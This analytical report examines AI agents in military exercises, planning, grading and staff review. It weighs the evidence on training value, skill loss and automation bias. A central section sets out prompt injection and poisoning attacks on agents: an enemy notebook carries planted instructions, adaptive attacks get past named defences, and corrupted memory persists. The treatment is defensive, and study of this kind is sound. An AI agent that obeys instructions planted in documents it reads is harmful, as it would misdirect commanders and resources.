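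In the expert's version, the 25th Division attacks eastward, crosses a river and seizes two objectives on the far side. In the generated version, it stops before the line where the expert's attack begins and does not cross the river, yet this move is still described as helping to seize the objectives. The students play that division's staff, so the mistake would have removed one of the hardest parts of their task. The generated paragraph is fluent and its abbreviations look correct, and the colour scheme would not have required anyone to check it. The mistake may have come from the estimated positions, and Hans and colleagues don't report whether an expert had corrected those first.

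A newer model might not omit the river. But one example isn't enough to tell how often such omissions happen, how much time the system saves or whether students learn as much from its scenarios. Hans and colleagues argue that several agents do better than one, but they didn't test one agent alone on the same paragraph.

### Reviewing what happened

After an exercise, participants normally hold an after-action review to discuss what went wrong and why. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, automate the written analysis of simulated battles. Their system produces five kinds of report, from an assessment of one battle to a comparison of many battles with different settings. A language model extracts the data, reconstructs the events, calls ordinary programs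 to draw charts and calculate hit rates, and then assesses both sides. Each report takes one to five minutes to produce.

Zhang and Li tested the system on five versions of one scenario, running each ten times. Three people and three language models scored the reports for accuracy (30%), practicality (30%), completeness (20%) and layout (20%). On reports covering ten runs, the human judges gave the best model an average of 7.8 out of 10. The same model got 6.0 when it wrote the whole report from one instruction, without the extra programs.

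That improvement may reflect better layout and completeness rather than better analysis. Those two criteria make up 40% of the score, so a rise of 4.7 points in each would explain the whole difference, and the simpler method had no program for drawing charts. A report with 3 out of 10 for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 7.9. Zhang and Li publish only total scores, so readers can't tell how accurate the reports were. Zhang and Li also didn't compare the reports with ones written by human analysts. Because the data came from simulated forces, the test doesn't show whether the system could explain a student's mistake.

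Teachers at the US Army War College, which trains senior officers, stay more closely involved. In an exercise described by War Room (2026), the college's online journal, they discuss the main results of each team's plan before a language model writes a summary, working within limits they set and drawing on course material. One teacher briefs the students immediately, and a detailed report follows within an hour. Because the people checking the summary have just discussed the same plan, they have a chance to notice false statements.

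### American projects and the evidence for them

Ender's Foundry, the Pentagon's priority project for simulation, is hard to assess. The Department of War memorandum that created it describes it in one sentence, which promises faster AI-enabled simulation and "feedback loops" between simulation, development and operations. This could mean that developers change their software after a simulated battle and that data from real operations are then used to correct the simulation, but the memorandum doesn't define the term. It also names no product, user or measure of success specific to the project.

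The U.S. Marine Corps agenda for the March 2026 workshop lists a 20-minute talk titled "TBS Agentic AI" by a lieutenant colonel from the Basic School (TBS), where new Marine officers train. It is unclear from the title whether the agents are for students, instructors or office work, or whether anyone had used them.

In the early summer of 2025, the Expeditionary Warfare School planned only one 90-minute lecture on AI for the academic year, but by the following February its students were planning with their own agents, according to the Marine Corps Association. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, instructors at the college built an AI-enabled wargame in a little over a week and tested it in a one-day exercise. Schools can evidently adopt these tools within weeks, but it takes much longer to find out whether students plan better with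 them.

A Marine Corps University tournament called Mindgame could provide some data. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that it is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Players will fight an AI opponent from the company Strategy Robot in battles with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. Afterwards they can ask a language model about their strengths and weaknesses. The win rate alone would be weak evidence about training. It would be more useful to know whether players did better against people after practising against the AI.

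The military evidence for tutoring is stronger, but it predates language models. In the early 2010s the US Navy tested the Digital Tutor, a program that taught sailors to maintain computer networks. Fletcher and Morrison, in *DARPA Digital Tutor* (2012), found that after 16 weeks its students were better at fixing faults than sailors with years of experience. The groups were small, and the developers modelled the program closely on expert human tutors in that one subject, so the result doesn't carry over to a general chatbot.

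At the Army's staff college, a newer tool called GARF drafts comments on students' papers. The U.S. Army says its assessments are 90–95% accurate, and instructors must review them before giving a grade. If that figure refers to single comments, a paper with ten comments would have a 40% to 65% chance of containing at least one wrong comment. This makes the instructor's review important, because students are still learning the subject and may not recognise the error.

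### How training can teach the wrong lesson

Students who play the same opponent often enough learn its habits. Suppose a computer enemy guards the bridge in nine games out of ten and leaves the ford open. Students who always choose the ford will usually get across and may conclude that they are good at river crossings, but the same habit would fail half the time against an enemy who guarded the ford in every second game. Fight Club International, a group that uses commercial games for military practice, finds scripted opponents useful for learning tactical mechanics according to doctrine, but less useful for critical thinking. Mindgame's opponent relies on game theory and should be harder to exploit. It might still fight unlike any real army, a problem of validity that also affects wargames.

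An agent can also teach false doctrine. The generated paragraph without the river crossing, for example, followed the conventions of a military order but was wrong in substance. A model may also have learned outdated rules from manuals that the Army has since replaced. Giving it the current manual helps, but it may still mix old rules with new ones. An experienced planner might notice these errors, but students lack that experience.

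When a model grades plans, students have a reason to write plans it will score highly. Since models favour answers like their own, an unusual but sound plan could get a low grade. This effect could grow over time if graded work is used to train new models. CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* proposes training military agents on the best plans and critiques that students produce. The agents may learn something valuable if experienced instructors choose that work, but if a model chooses it, each new agent will learn the previous one's preferences and pass them on to the next class.

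Human examiners may also give too much weight to fluency. In the U.S. Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, teachers gave commercial AI models the college's final oral examination, and no teacher failed any model. The models may be good at strategy, or the examination may reward confident discussion more than sound judgement. Comparing the examiners' marks with the models' performance in a wargame would help to decide between these explanations.

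Finally, exercises can wrongly teach units that the tool always works. Hegseth's January memorandum orders a funding review for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. This encourages units to try the new tools, but it also gives organisers a reason to leave them switched on throughout. Formal instruction is short so far. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* requires all Marines to take one online course of about 45 minutes. Commanders may eventually get more, since the Marines held a four-day pilot course on agents in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Agentic AI Commanders Course*).

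### Losing the ability to plan

Officers who stop drafting plans may become worse at noticing what a plan is missing. In the staff college trial of mission analysis, the agents saved time, but the students who worked by hand got about five hours' practice in reading an order and arguing about it. The most relevant measurements of skill loss come from aviation, medicine and schools, so they can suggest what might happen to a military staff but not how large the effect would be.

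Pilots are probably the closest comparison. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. A staff officer might similarly remember how to write an order but struggle to follow a convoy without the shared map. The researchers hadn't tested the same pilots years earlier, so they couldn't show that automation had caused the weakness.

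In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI to spot growths that can become cancer. Experienced doctors working without the AI found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

The best-controlled evidence is about learning a skill rather than losing one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on mathematics practice problems than students who never had one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Another group, whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers, scored 127% higher in practice and not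 significantly lower on the exam. A military school could follow the same principle by having students sketch their own courses of action before an agent comments on them.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. If agents shorten an exercise, a staff can run more of them, and officers already rely on computers for work their predecessors did by hand. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the tool will be available. Suppose two staffs would get these scores for the quality of their plans:

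| Staff | With the agents | Without the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Always practised with agents | 90 | 55 |
| Also practised by hand | 80 | 75 |

The staff that always practised with agents would do better on average only if the agents worked more than two-thirds of the time. A headquarters can't safely assume that, as an office could, when an enemy is jamming its radios and attacking its network. The average also doesn't show the worst case, and a commander may care more about avoiding a score of 55 than about reaching 90.

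### Exercises that prepare people for failure

Filling such a table with real numbers would require comparing staffs that use agents with staffs that don't. A military school could randomly assign similarly trained students to the two kinds of staff, give them the same problem and have graders mark the plans without knowing who wrote them. Later, both groups would plan a new operation without agents. Schools already have the students, problems and graders. A proposal in Small Wars Journal describes a related experiment, in which military schools would test AI on grading papers as a low-risk way to learn about its use in command decisions.

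In a simpler exercise, the organisers could cut off the agents halfway through without warning. They could record how long the staff takes to produce a usable order, and whether it can still find the fuel figures and unit positions. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that wargamers learn to fight when disconnected and outnumbered. The organisers should also test a partial failure, in which an agent keeps answering from data two days old. Unlike a blank screen, this may go unnoticed until a convoy reaches a ford that has since flooded.

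Organisers can test whether people check an agent's work by planting errors in it. They might change the depth of a ford, count one villager's report twice or remove a river crossing from a draft order. Omissions deserve particular attention because they leave nothing on the page that looks wrong. The organisers would record how many errors the staff caught and how long that took. They would also record how many sound recommendations the staff rejected, because otherwise a staff that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

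One exercise won't precisely measure how often a staff catches planted errors. If it catches eight of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%, so a school would need to combine the results of several classes. Planting more errors in each exercise would produce data faster but would also make the staff unusually suspicious. In real work, hundreds of correct recommendations may come before a wrong one, and people check less carefully after such a long run of correct answers.

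Exercise organisers need to list every error they plant and remove them all afterwards. If a false depth for a ford stayed in a shared database, another unit's agent could later use it in a real plan.

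## Attacks on the agents themselves

An enemy could also plant a false depth for a ford in a document it expects an AI agent to read, and could add instructions for the agent to the same document. A human analyst who found orders addressed to her in a captured notebook would ignore them and report them as odd, but an agent might follow them.

### Why an agent can mistake data for an order

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the officer's request and the document it has to read as a single piece of text. It then generates the text most likely to come next. Nothing in this process marks which parts are instructions and which are information.

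David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be completely prevented. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a command into a form and the database runs it. Engineers solved this by setting the command before adding the visitor's text, so that the database could never treat that text as a command. He argues that language models have no equivalent boundary. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without authority can get it to misuse the authority it has. He advises designers to limit the damage, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

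An intelligence agent's job is to read captured documents, intercepted messages and foreign websites, which come from the enemy or from people the enemy can influence. A headquarters therefore can't avoid the problem by refusing to read hostile text.

### How much gets past the defences

Some defences filter text by searching it for hidden instructions before the model reads it. Others restrict the agent's actions. A program outside the model checks each action against rules based on the officer's request and blocks anything the task doesn't need.

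*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models doing civilian tasks such as banking and booking travel. It compared a fixed attack with attacks that adapted to the defence. The table shows how often each type of attack succeeded against agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Main method | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
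| PIGuard | Filters text | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without any defence, the adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time. Progent, which also restricts actions, reduced this to 7.7%. PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack was therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an enemy who changed tactics.

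The defences also made the agents less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text the agents needed. Progent cut that share by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of information came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

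GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones can be much more resistant. The fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, even without a defence. But attackers can also use better models, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that resistance fell as the attacking model became stronger.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on another small model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack the team wrote to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small test with one handwritten attack. Ma and colleagues measured 7.7%, which suggests that a more thorough attacker can get further, although the two teams used different models.

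A low success rate is also less reassuring if the enemy can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be higher, at 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Some targets evidently resist repeated attacks, but most were compromised within a hundred attempts.

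These tests may exaggerate the danger because the attackers could see whether an attempt had worked. An enemy who leaves a notebook to be found usually can't. However, an enemy who knows which commercial model a headquarters uses can practise on the same model beforehand.

How an officer words a task also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the document. "List the bridges this report mentions" is therefore a safer request than "do whatever this report requires". Asking an agent to scan all incoming reports for anything important is closer to the riskier request.

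Ordinary code can also check a model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. It reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a program that checked the model's answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works well when programmers can specify what to look for, such as a password, but it can't detect a false claim that a bridge is safe.

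### Poisoned data and corrupted memory

In a poisoning attack, an attacker puts false or biased examples into a model's training text or alters a reference document that agents retrieve later. Poisoned training data can affect every agent built on the model, and developers may have to retrain the model to remove the effect. A false weight limit for a bridge in a reference database affects only the agents that retrieve it, and a clerk can correct it once someone notices.

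The defence begins with controlling who can change a record and keeping its earlier versions. In May 2026 six cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends checking critical facts against several sources and being able to restore a system to a known good version. For the bridge, an agent could compare the recorded limit with an engineer's signed survey. Comparing it with another copy of the altered database would not reveal the change, because both would show the same limit.

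An attack can outlast the document that carried it if the agent saves what it read to memory. Suppose an agent reads a planted message on Monday and saves a note that a certain informant is always reliable. Staff delete the message on Tuesday, but on Friday the agent reads its own note and trusts the informant's next report. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, describes a similar danger in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), its guidance on a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It says an attacker can use earlier context to prepare an agent for an unsafe result later.

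A headquarters could bar agents that read hostile material from writing to shared memory. If those agents need to keep notes, each note should carry its source and an expiry date, so that staff who discover a planted message can find and delete everything derived from it. With these measures, agents also lose some useful information, and officers may have to repeat instructions.

### Permissions that are too broad

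What an attacker can do with a hijacked agent depends on the agent's permissions. The joint guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

The NSA describes a weakness in a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Users gave the tool access to all their projects, public and private, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private files and publish them. Giving it access only to the project they were working on would have prevented this.

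David C recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading an enemy notebook would then have almost no privileges. It could still extract claims for someone else to assess, but it couldn't search the supply database or send orders. The agencies' guidance similarly proposes separating the roles of agents that read and agents that act, and checking permission at each action instead of once at the start.

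A drawback of this separation is that an agent that can't look anything up may not notice that a place name in the notebook is a misspelling of a village on the map. A second agent, which never sees the original text, would have to check this.

### One captured document and three agents

Suppose a patrol finds a notebook the enemy left in an abandoned truck. One page claims that enemy troops have withdrawn from the northern bank of the river. Another contains text written to make an AI agent report the withdrawal as confirmed and request fuel for an advance.

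In a headquarters without protections, the intelligence agent writes that several sources confirm the withdrawal. The planning agent sees only this summary and ranks a northern crossing first. The supply agent reads the plan and sends 40 fuel trucks north. The next intelligence summary then cites the plan and the truck movements as further evidence that the northern bank is safe. Four records now indicate that the bank is safe, but all of them are based on the notebook.

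| Protection | What it stops | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence agent can only fill in a form with the claim, place and date | The notebook can't trigger a fuel request or change its own reliability grade | The false claim of a withdrawal |
| A separate program adds the label "one captured document, unconfirmed", which agents can't edit | The planning agent can't count the claim as several reports | A plan that relies on the notebook, with a warning |
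| A supply officer must approve the truck movement | The trucks stay where they are while a drone checks the northern bank | The movement, if the officer approves without looking at the source |

The form protects the planning agent only if its fields limit what the intelligence agent can write. If the intelligence agent can write freely under "remarks", it may copy the enemy's instruction there and pass it to the planning agent. The NSA advises developers to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have vetted the tool.

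Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most labelling systems trust whatever the user enters. If a clerk pastes a page of the notebook into a request, the program will treat the enemy's words as the clerk's. One system also trusts any text that has no label. Treating unlabelled text as hostile would be safer, but staff would then have to clear a lot of harmless material.

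Adding more agents to review actions won't necessarily help. The joint guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. But it also warns that one compromised agent can exploit the way others reach agreement. If three agents review the truck movement using the same false summary, their approval is no evidence that the summary is true. At least one reviewer needs to see the original label, or new evidence such as the drone's pictures.

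### Secrets that emerge from combined records

An agent can also reveal a secret that isn't written down anywhere. Suppose a maintenance database lists 30 armoured vehicles that use depot 7, without naming their unit, and shows that 18 can't move until they get new engines. A supply database shows that the engines will arrive in 40 days. A deployment database shows that the vehicles at depot 7 belong to the 2nd Battalion, which must reach the river in 20 days. Together, the three databases reveal that the battalion will probably arrive with only 12 of its 30 vehicles.

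This is called disclosure by inference. An agent with access to all three databases could include the figure in its answer to a routine question about transport. An enemy who stole that answer would have the figure without breaking into any of the databases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent systems attract attackers partly because they bring so much sensitive information together.

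A filter that searches for known secrets wouldn't catch the figure, because "40%" appears in none of the records. The system should rate an answer's sensitivity by what the combined records reveal. It could let most agents read only two of the three databases and log every query that combines databases. These limits have to apply to each user as well as each agent, or someone could get half the answer from each of two agents.

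Commanders need to know which units will struggle to stay ready, but an enemy would want the same information. A headquarters can't ban that question, so it has to limit who may ask it and where the answer goes.

### What a classified network keeps out

Cutting a network off from the internet blocks several attacks. Outsiders can't message the agents directly, and the agents can't open a malicious website or load a tool from a public collection. A hijacked agent would also find it much harder to send files abroad.

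But isolation doesn't keep out hostile text that staff bring in themselves. Analysts would scan the notebook into the classified network because they work there. A model may also have been poisoned before it arrived, and disconnecting it from the internet won't fix that. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models leaves little time to look for such flaws.

Isolating a network also doesn't protect against insiders or broad permissions. Many organisations share the intelligence agencies' main top-secret network, so a readiness figure could reach many people who don't need it without leaving the network. Some attacks can also succeed without sending any data out. For example, the enemy who planted the notebook wants the trucks to move, and can watch them from the northern bank.

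The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. The same principle could apply inside a classified network, where an agent that reads captured documents would have no access to readiness records.

### Official advice and the missing military tests

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped to write the agencies' joint guidance, but the guidance is much more cautious than the Pentagon's plans. It tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Agent Network turns intelligence into options for commanders, which is sensitive and not low-risk. The guidance is general advice, though, and the Pentagon may decide that speed justifies more risk or that its own protections are better.

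In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that safeguards may include live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt an agent. Monitoring might catch the intelligence agent requesting fuel, which is outside its role, but would be less likely to catch it writing a false summary, because writing summaries is part of its job.

Tests of civilian agents give only a rough idea of how well military ones would withstand attack. DARPA has a programme called SABER to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most attacks have been demonstrated in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the AI.

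SABER covers autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, not software for command staffs. One of its contracts runs until January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026), a website that tracks government contracts. Its results may show how camouflage or false signals can mislead a vehicle's sensors, but not whether a planning agent would treat the contents of an enemy notebook as true. A red team could test that by planting such documents in a staff exercise and recording how far each false claim and instruction spread.

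## Human approval of machine recommendations

If a planted notebook fools the agents, the last safeguard is the supply officer who has to approve the truck movement. Officials describing military AI nearly always point to human approval as a safeguard. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as writing that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But an officer can make the final decision without having had a real chance to notice a mistake.

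### Forms of human control

A commander can approve each of a system's actions, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or set limits in advance and let it work within them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes settings for all three in the US Navy's AEGIS air-defence system. AEGIS controls weapons, but the same choices apply to an agent that moves trucks.

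| Form of control | In AEGIS | With a supply agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The system reports a threat and a sailor decides whether to fire | The agent proposes moving 40 trucks and waits for an answer | The officer may approve out of habit |
| Supervising with power to stop | The system fires unless a sailor halts it | The agent sends the trucks unless an officer cancels within ten minutes | The officer has to notice the mistake in time |
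| Setting limits in advance | The system removes radar tracks from the display if they fit preset criteria | The agent may move up to five trucks within one district | The limits may not suit a new situation |

Approval and supervision differ mainly in what happens when the officer does nothing. If she is asleep or busy, an agent that needs her approval to send trucks will not send them, but one she only supervises will. Supervision is also hard to sustain. After automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to Breaking Defense.

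Army Cyber Command's governance board sets limits for each task in advance. Nichols would go further and have agents carry out missions within their commander's intent even when they can't reach the commander, who would be responsible for the risk. His experience comes from a hobby project in which a group of agents looks for underpriced computer hardware. A bad purchase costs him some money, so his experience is weak evidence about agents that move a brigade's fuel.

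### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent asks a supply officer to send 40 fuel trucks north. To review the request properly, she needs time to read and check it. She also needs information that didn't pass through the agent, such as a drone's pictures of the northern bank. If the plan relies on the enemy's notebook, a summary of that notebook isn't an independent check. She has to know enough about convoys and the software's usual mistakes to recognise a bad request. She also needs the authority to refuse, and to be able to ask for another hour without harming her career.

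Losing any one of these can make the others useless. According to CNN's sources, commanders in the Minab strike had warnings about outdated records but approved targets anyway to save time. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), the analyst Noah Sylvia says the faster tempo of that war put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Officers who review targets carefully will look slow if their superiors judge them by the number of targets they produce.

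Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in use, because problems such as opacity come from its design. This is a fair description of the information on the screen, which staff can't easily change in the field. But a commander can still give reviewers more time or back them when they refuse to approve a recommendation.

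Even an ideal reviewer can't weigh an option the agent has already dropped, such as the ford. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) takes its title from this problem.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a headquarters receives 200 recommendations a day, of which 20 (10%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors approves six wrong recommendations, while a hurried reviewer who catches 20% approves 16. Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations, and the table includes illustrative rates for this. Its last two columns give the total harm from both kinds of mistake, counting each rejected correct recommendation as 1 and each approved wrong one as either 1 or 10.

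| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Errors approved | Correct advice lost | Cost if an error costs 1 | Cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Hurried | 20% | 2% | 16 | 4 | 20 | 164 |
| Careful | 70% | 5% | 6 | 9 | 15 | 69 |
| Distrustful | 90% | 45% | 2 | 81 | 83 | 101 |

If approving an error and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, using the distrustful reviewer is much worse than having no reviewer. She is the best choice only if approving an error is more than 18 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That could easily be true of a strike that might kill civilians, but it is very unlikely to be true of an order for fuel filters. A headquarters therefore needs different levels of suspicion for different kinds of recommendations.

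Reviewers may hurry because of their workload rather than carelessness. One person checking 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all 200 takes about 33 hours, slightly more than four reviewers can do in one shift.

### Experiments on trust and distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence or judgement should have led one to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject useful advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers have found signs of both.

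*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, attributed to an AI in some rounds and a human analyst in others, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. When it was attributed to an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time, those with some background 25%, and those with the most 16%.

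Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much, but the rates at which participants changed their answers include changes from wrong to right, which aren't automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, when guessing would have given 2.5. Many of them could hardly do the task, so they had good reason to take advice.

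*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were also students, working without anyone waiting for their answers.

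Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers counted a rejection whenever a participant kept their first answer, and they write that they used only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. But they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, who received about 519 AI recommendations in all the easier rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

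*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides stronger evidence of distrust, from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when expected civilian harm was high. The difference disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

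Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. One is that approval rates alone don't show whether the recommendations were good, so they can't show whether refusing more strikes was wise or wasteful. Survey participants also don't have hundreds of targets waiting or a superior asking for more.

Researchers in Australia observed participants in simulated battles. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, people may sometimes give no weight to a tool's data. A headquarters where this happened would benefit little from a better tool, and its officers' decisions would not show how good the tool was.

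Trust also depends on how reliable the software has been. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better agents reduced the wrong recommendations in the example from 20 a day to four, and the reviewer, now used to good advice, caught 20% of them instead of 70%. About three errors a day would reach the commander instead of six, a drop of about half, even though the agents made 80% fewer errors.

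### Patriot and the Vincennes

Accidents with air-defence systems in combat show both tendencies. In Iraq in 2003, the Army's Patriot system misidentified two allied aircraft, and the attacks that followed killed three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point to Army guidance that made automatic operation the default and to training that relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, the decision was left to a human operator, who confirmed the wrong identification.

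In 1988 the opposite happened on the USS Vincennes while it was fighting Iranian ships. Its AEGIS system correctly identified an Iranian airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The Navy had trained its crews to put their own judgement ahead of the system's, so the two services' opposite policies each failed at least once.

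The Patriot crews also had to identify rare missile attacks among many friendly flights. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of the war included nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 flights, nearly all of them friendly. If the system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both accidents to the software's developers having too little contact with its users. If that is right, better operator training would have removed only part of the danger.

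### Israel's target recommendations in Gaza

The most disputed example of review under pressure is Israel's use of software to recommend targets in Gaza. Much of the public account comes from Israeli military sources who spoke to +972 Magazine. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of their claims, a system called Lavender scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a Hamas militant, and another program, "Where's Daddy", sends an alert when a suspect has returned home.

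*Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War*, published by This is Beirut, puts Lavender's output at several hundred potential targets a day. Reports also claimed that many officers approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader posted on Schneier's blog. At that speed, one officer could approve 300 targets in 100 minutes, compared with 50 hours at ten minutes per target.

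The Israeli army says the tools assist decisions and that a human operator must validate each strike. It also says its estimates of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict, according to the NZ Herald. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends the army's conduct, relying partly on briefings the army gave its authors. The army's statement about validation doesn't contradict the main allegation, because an officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds has still validated the strike.

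Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds is probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post report, they write that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. Accounts of the rules on civilian deaths also suggest that commanders' choices mattered. The NZ Herald quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, as saying that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The human rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, says the figure rose to about 15 for a low-level militant in the Gaza war.

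If these accounts are right, many of the deaths may have resulted from the rules commanders set rather than from reviewers' mistakes. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) argues that some outcomes may reflect reckless or intentional decisions by senior leaders. A reviewer with an hour for each target would still approve the strikes that the rules allowed, so giving reviewers more time would save few lives unless commanders also changed the rules.

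Outsiders can't yet settle the dispute because they haven't verified the time officers spent on each target, Lavender's error rate, the share of its suggestions that officers refused or the number of strikes that began with it. *Black Box Warfare* doesn't settle it either, because soldiers may distrust software when they consider one strike in a survey and still approve hundreds of its suggestions when their commanders demand targets.

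### Ways to improve review

| Remedy | How it could help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show the sources | The officer can see that three reports come from one villager | She may trust a neat explanation without opening the evidence |
| Ask for a human judgement first | She forms a view before the software's answer influences it | It takes longer, and she needs the original evidence |
| Plant errors | The headquarters learns how many mistakes its reviewers catch | Someone may act on a planted error |
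| Limit the volume | Each recommendation gets more time | Good recommendations wait or expire |
| Add a second reviewer | One person may see what the other missed | The second may simply trust the first |

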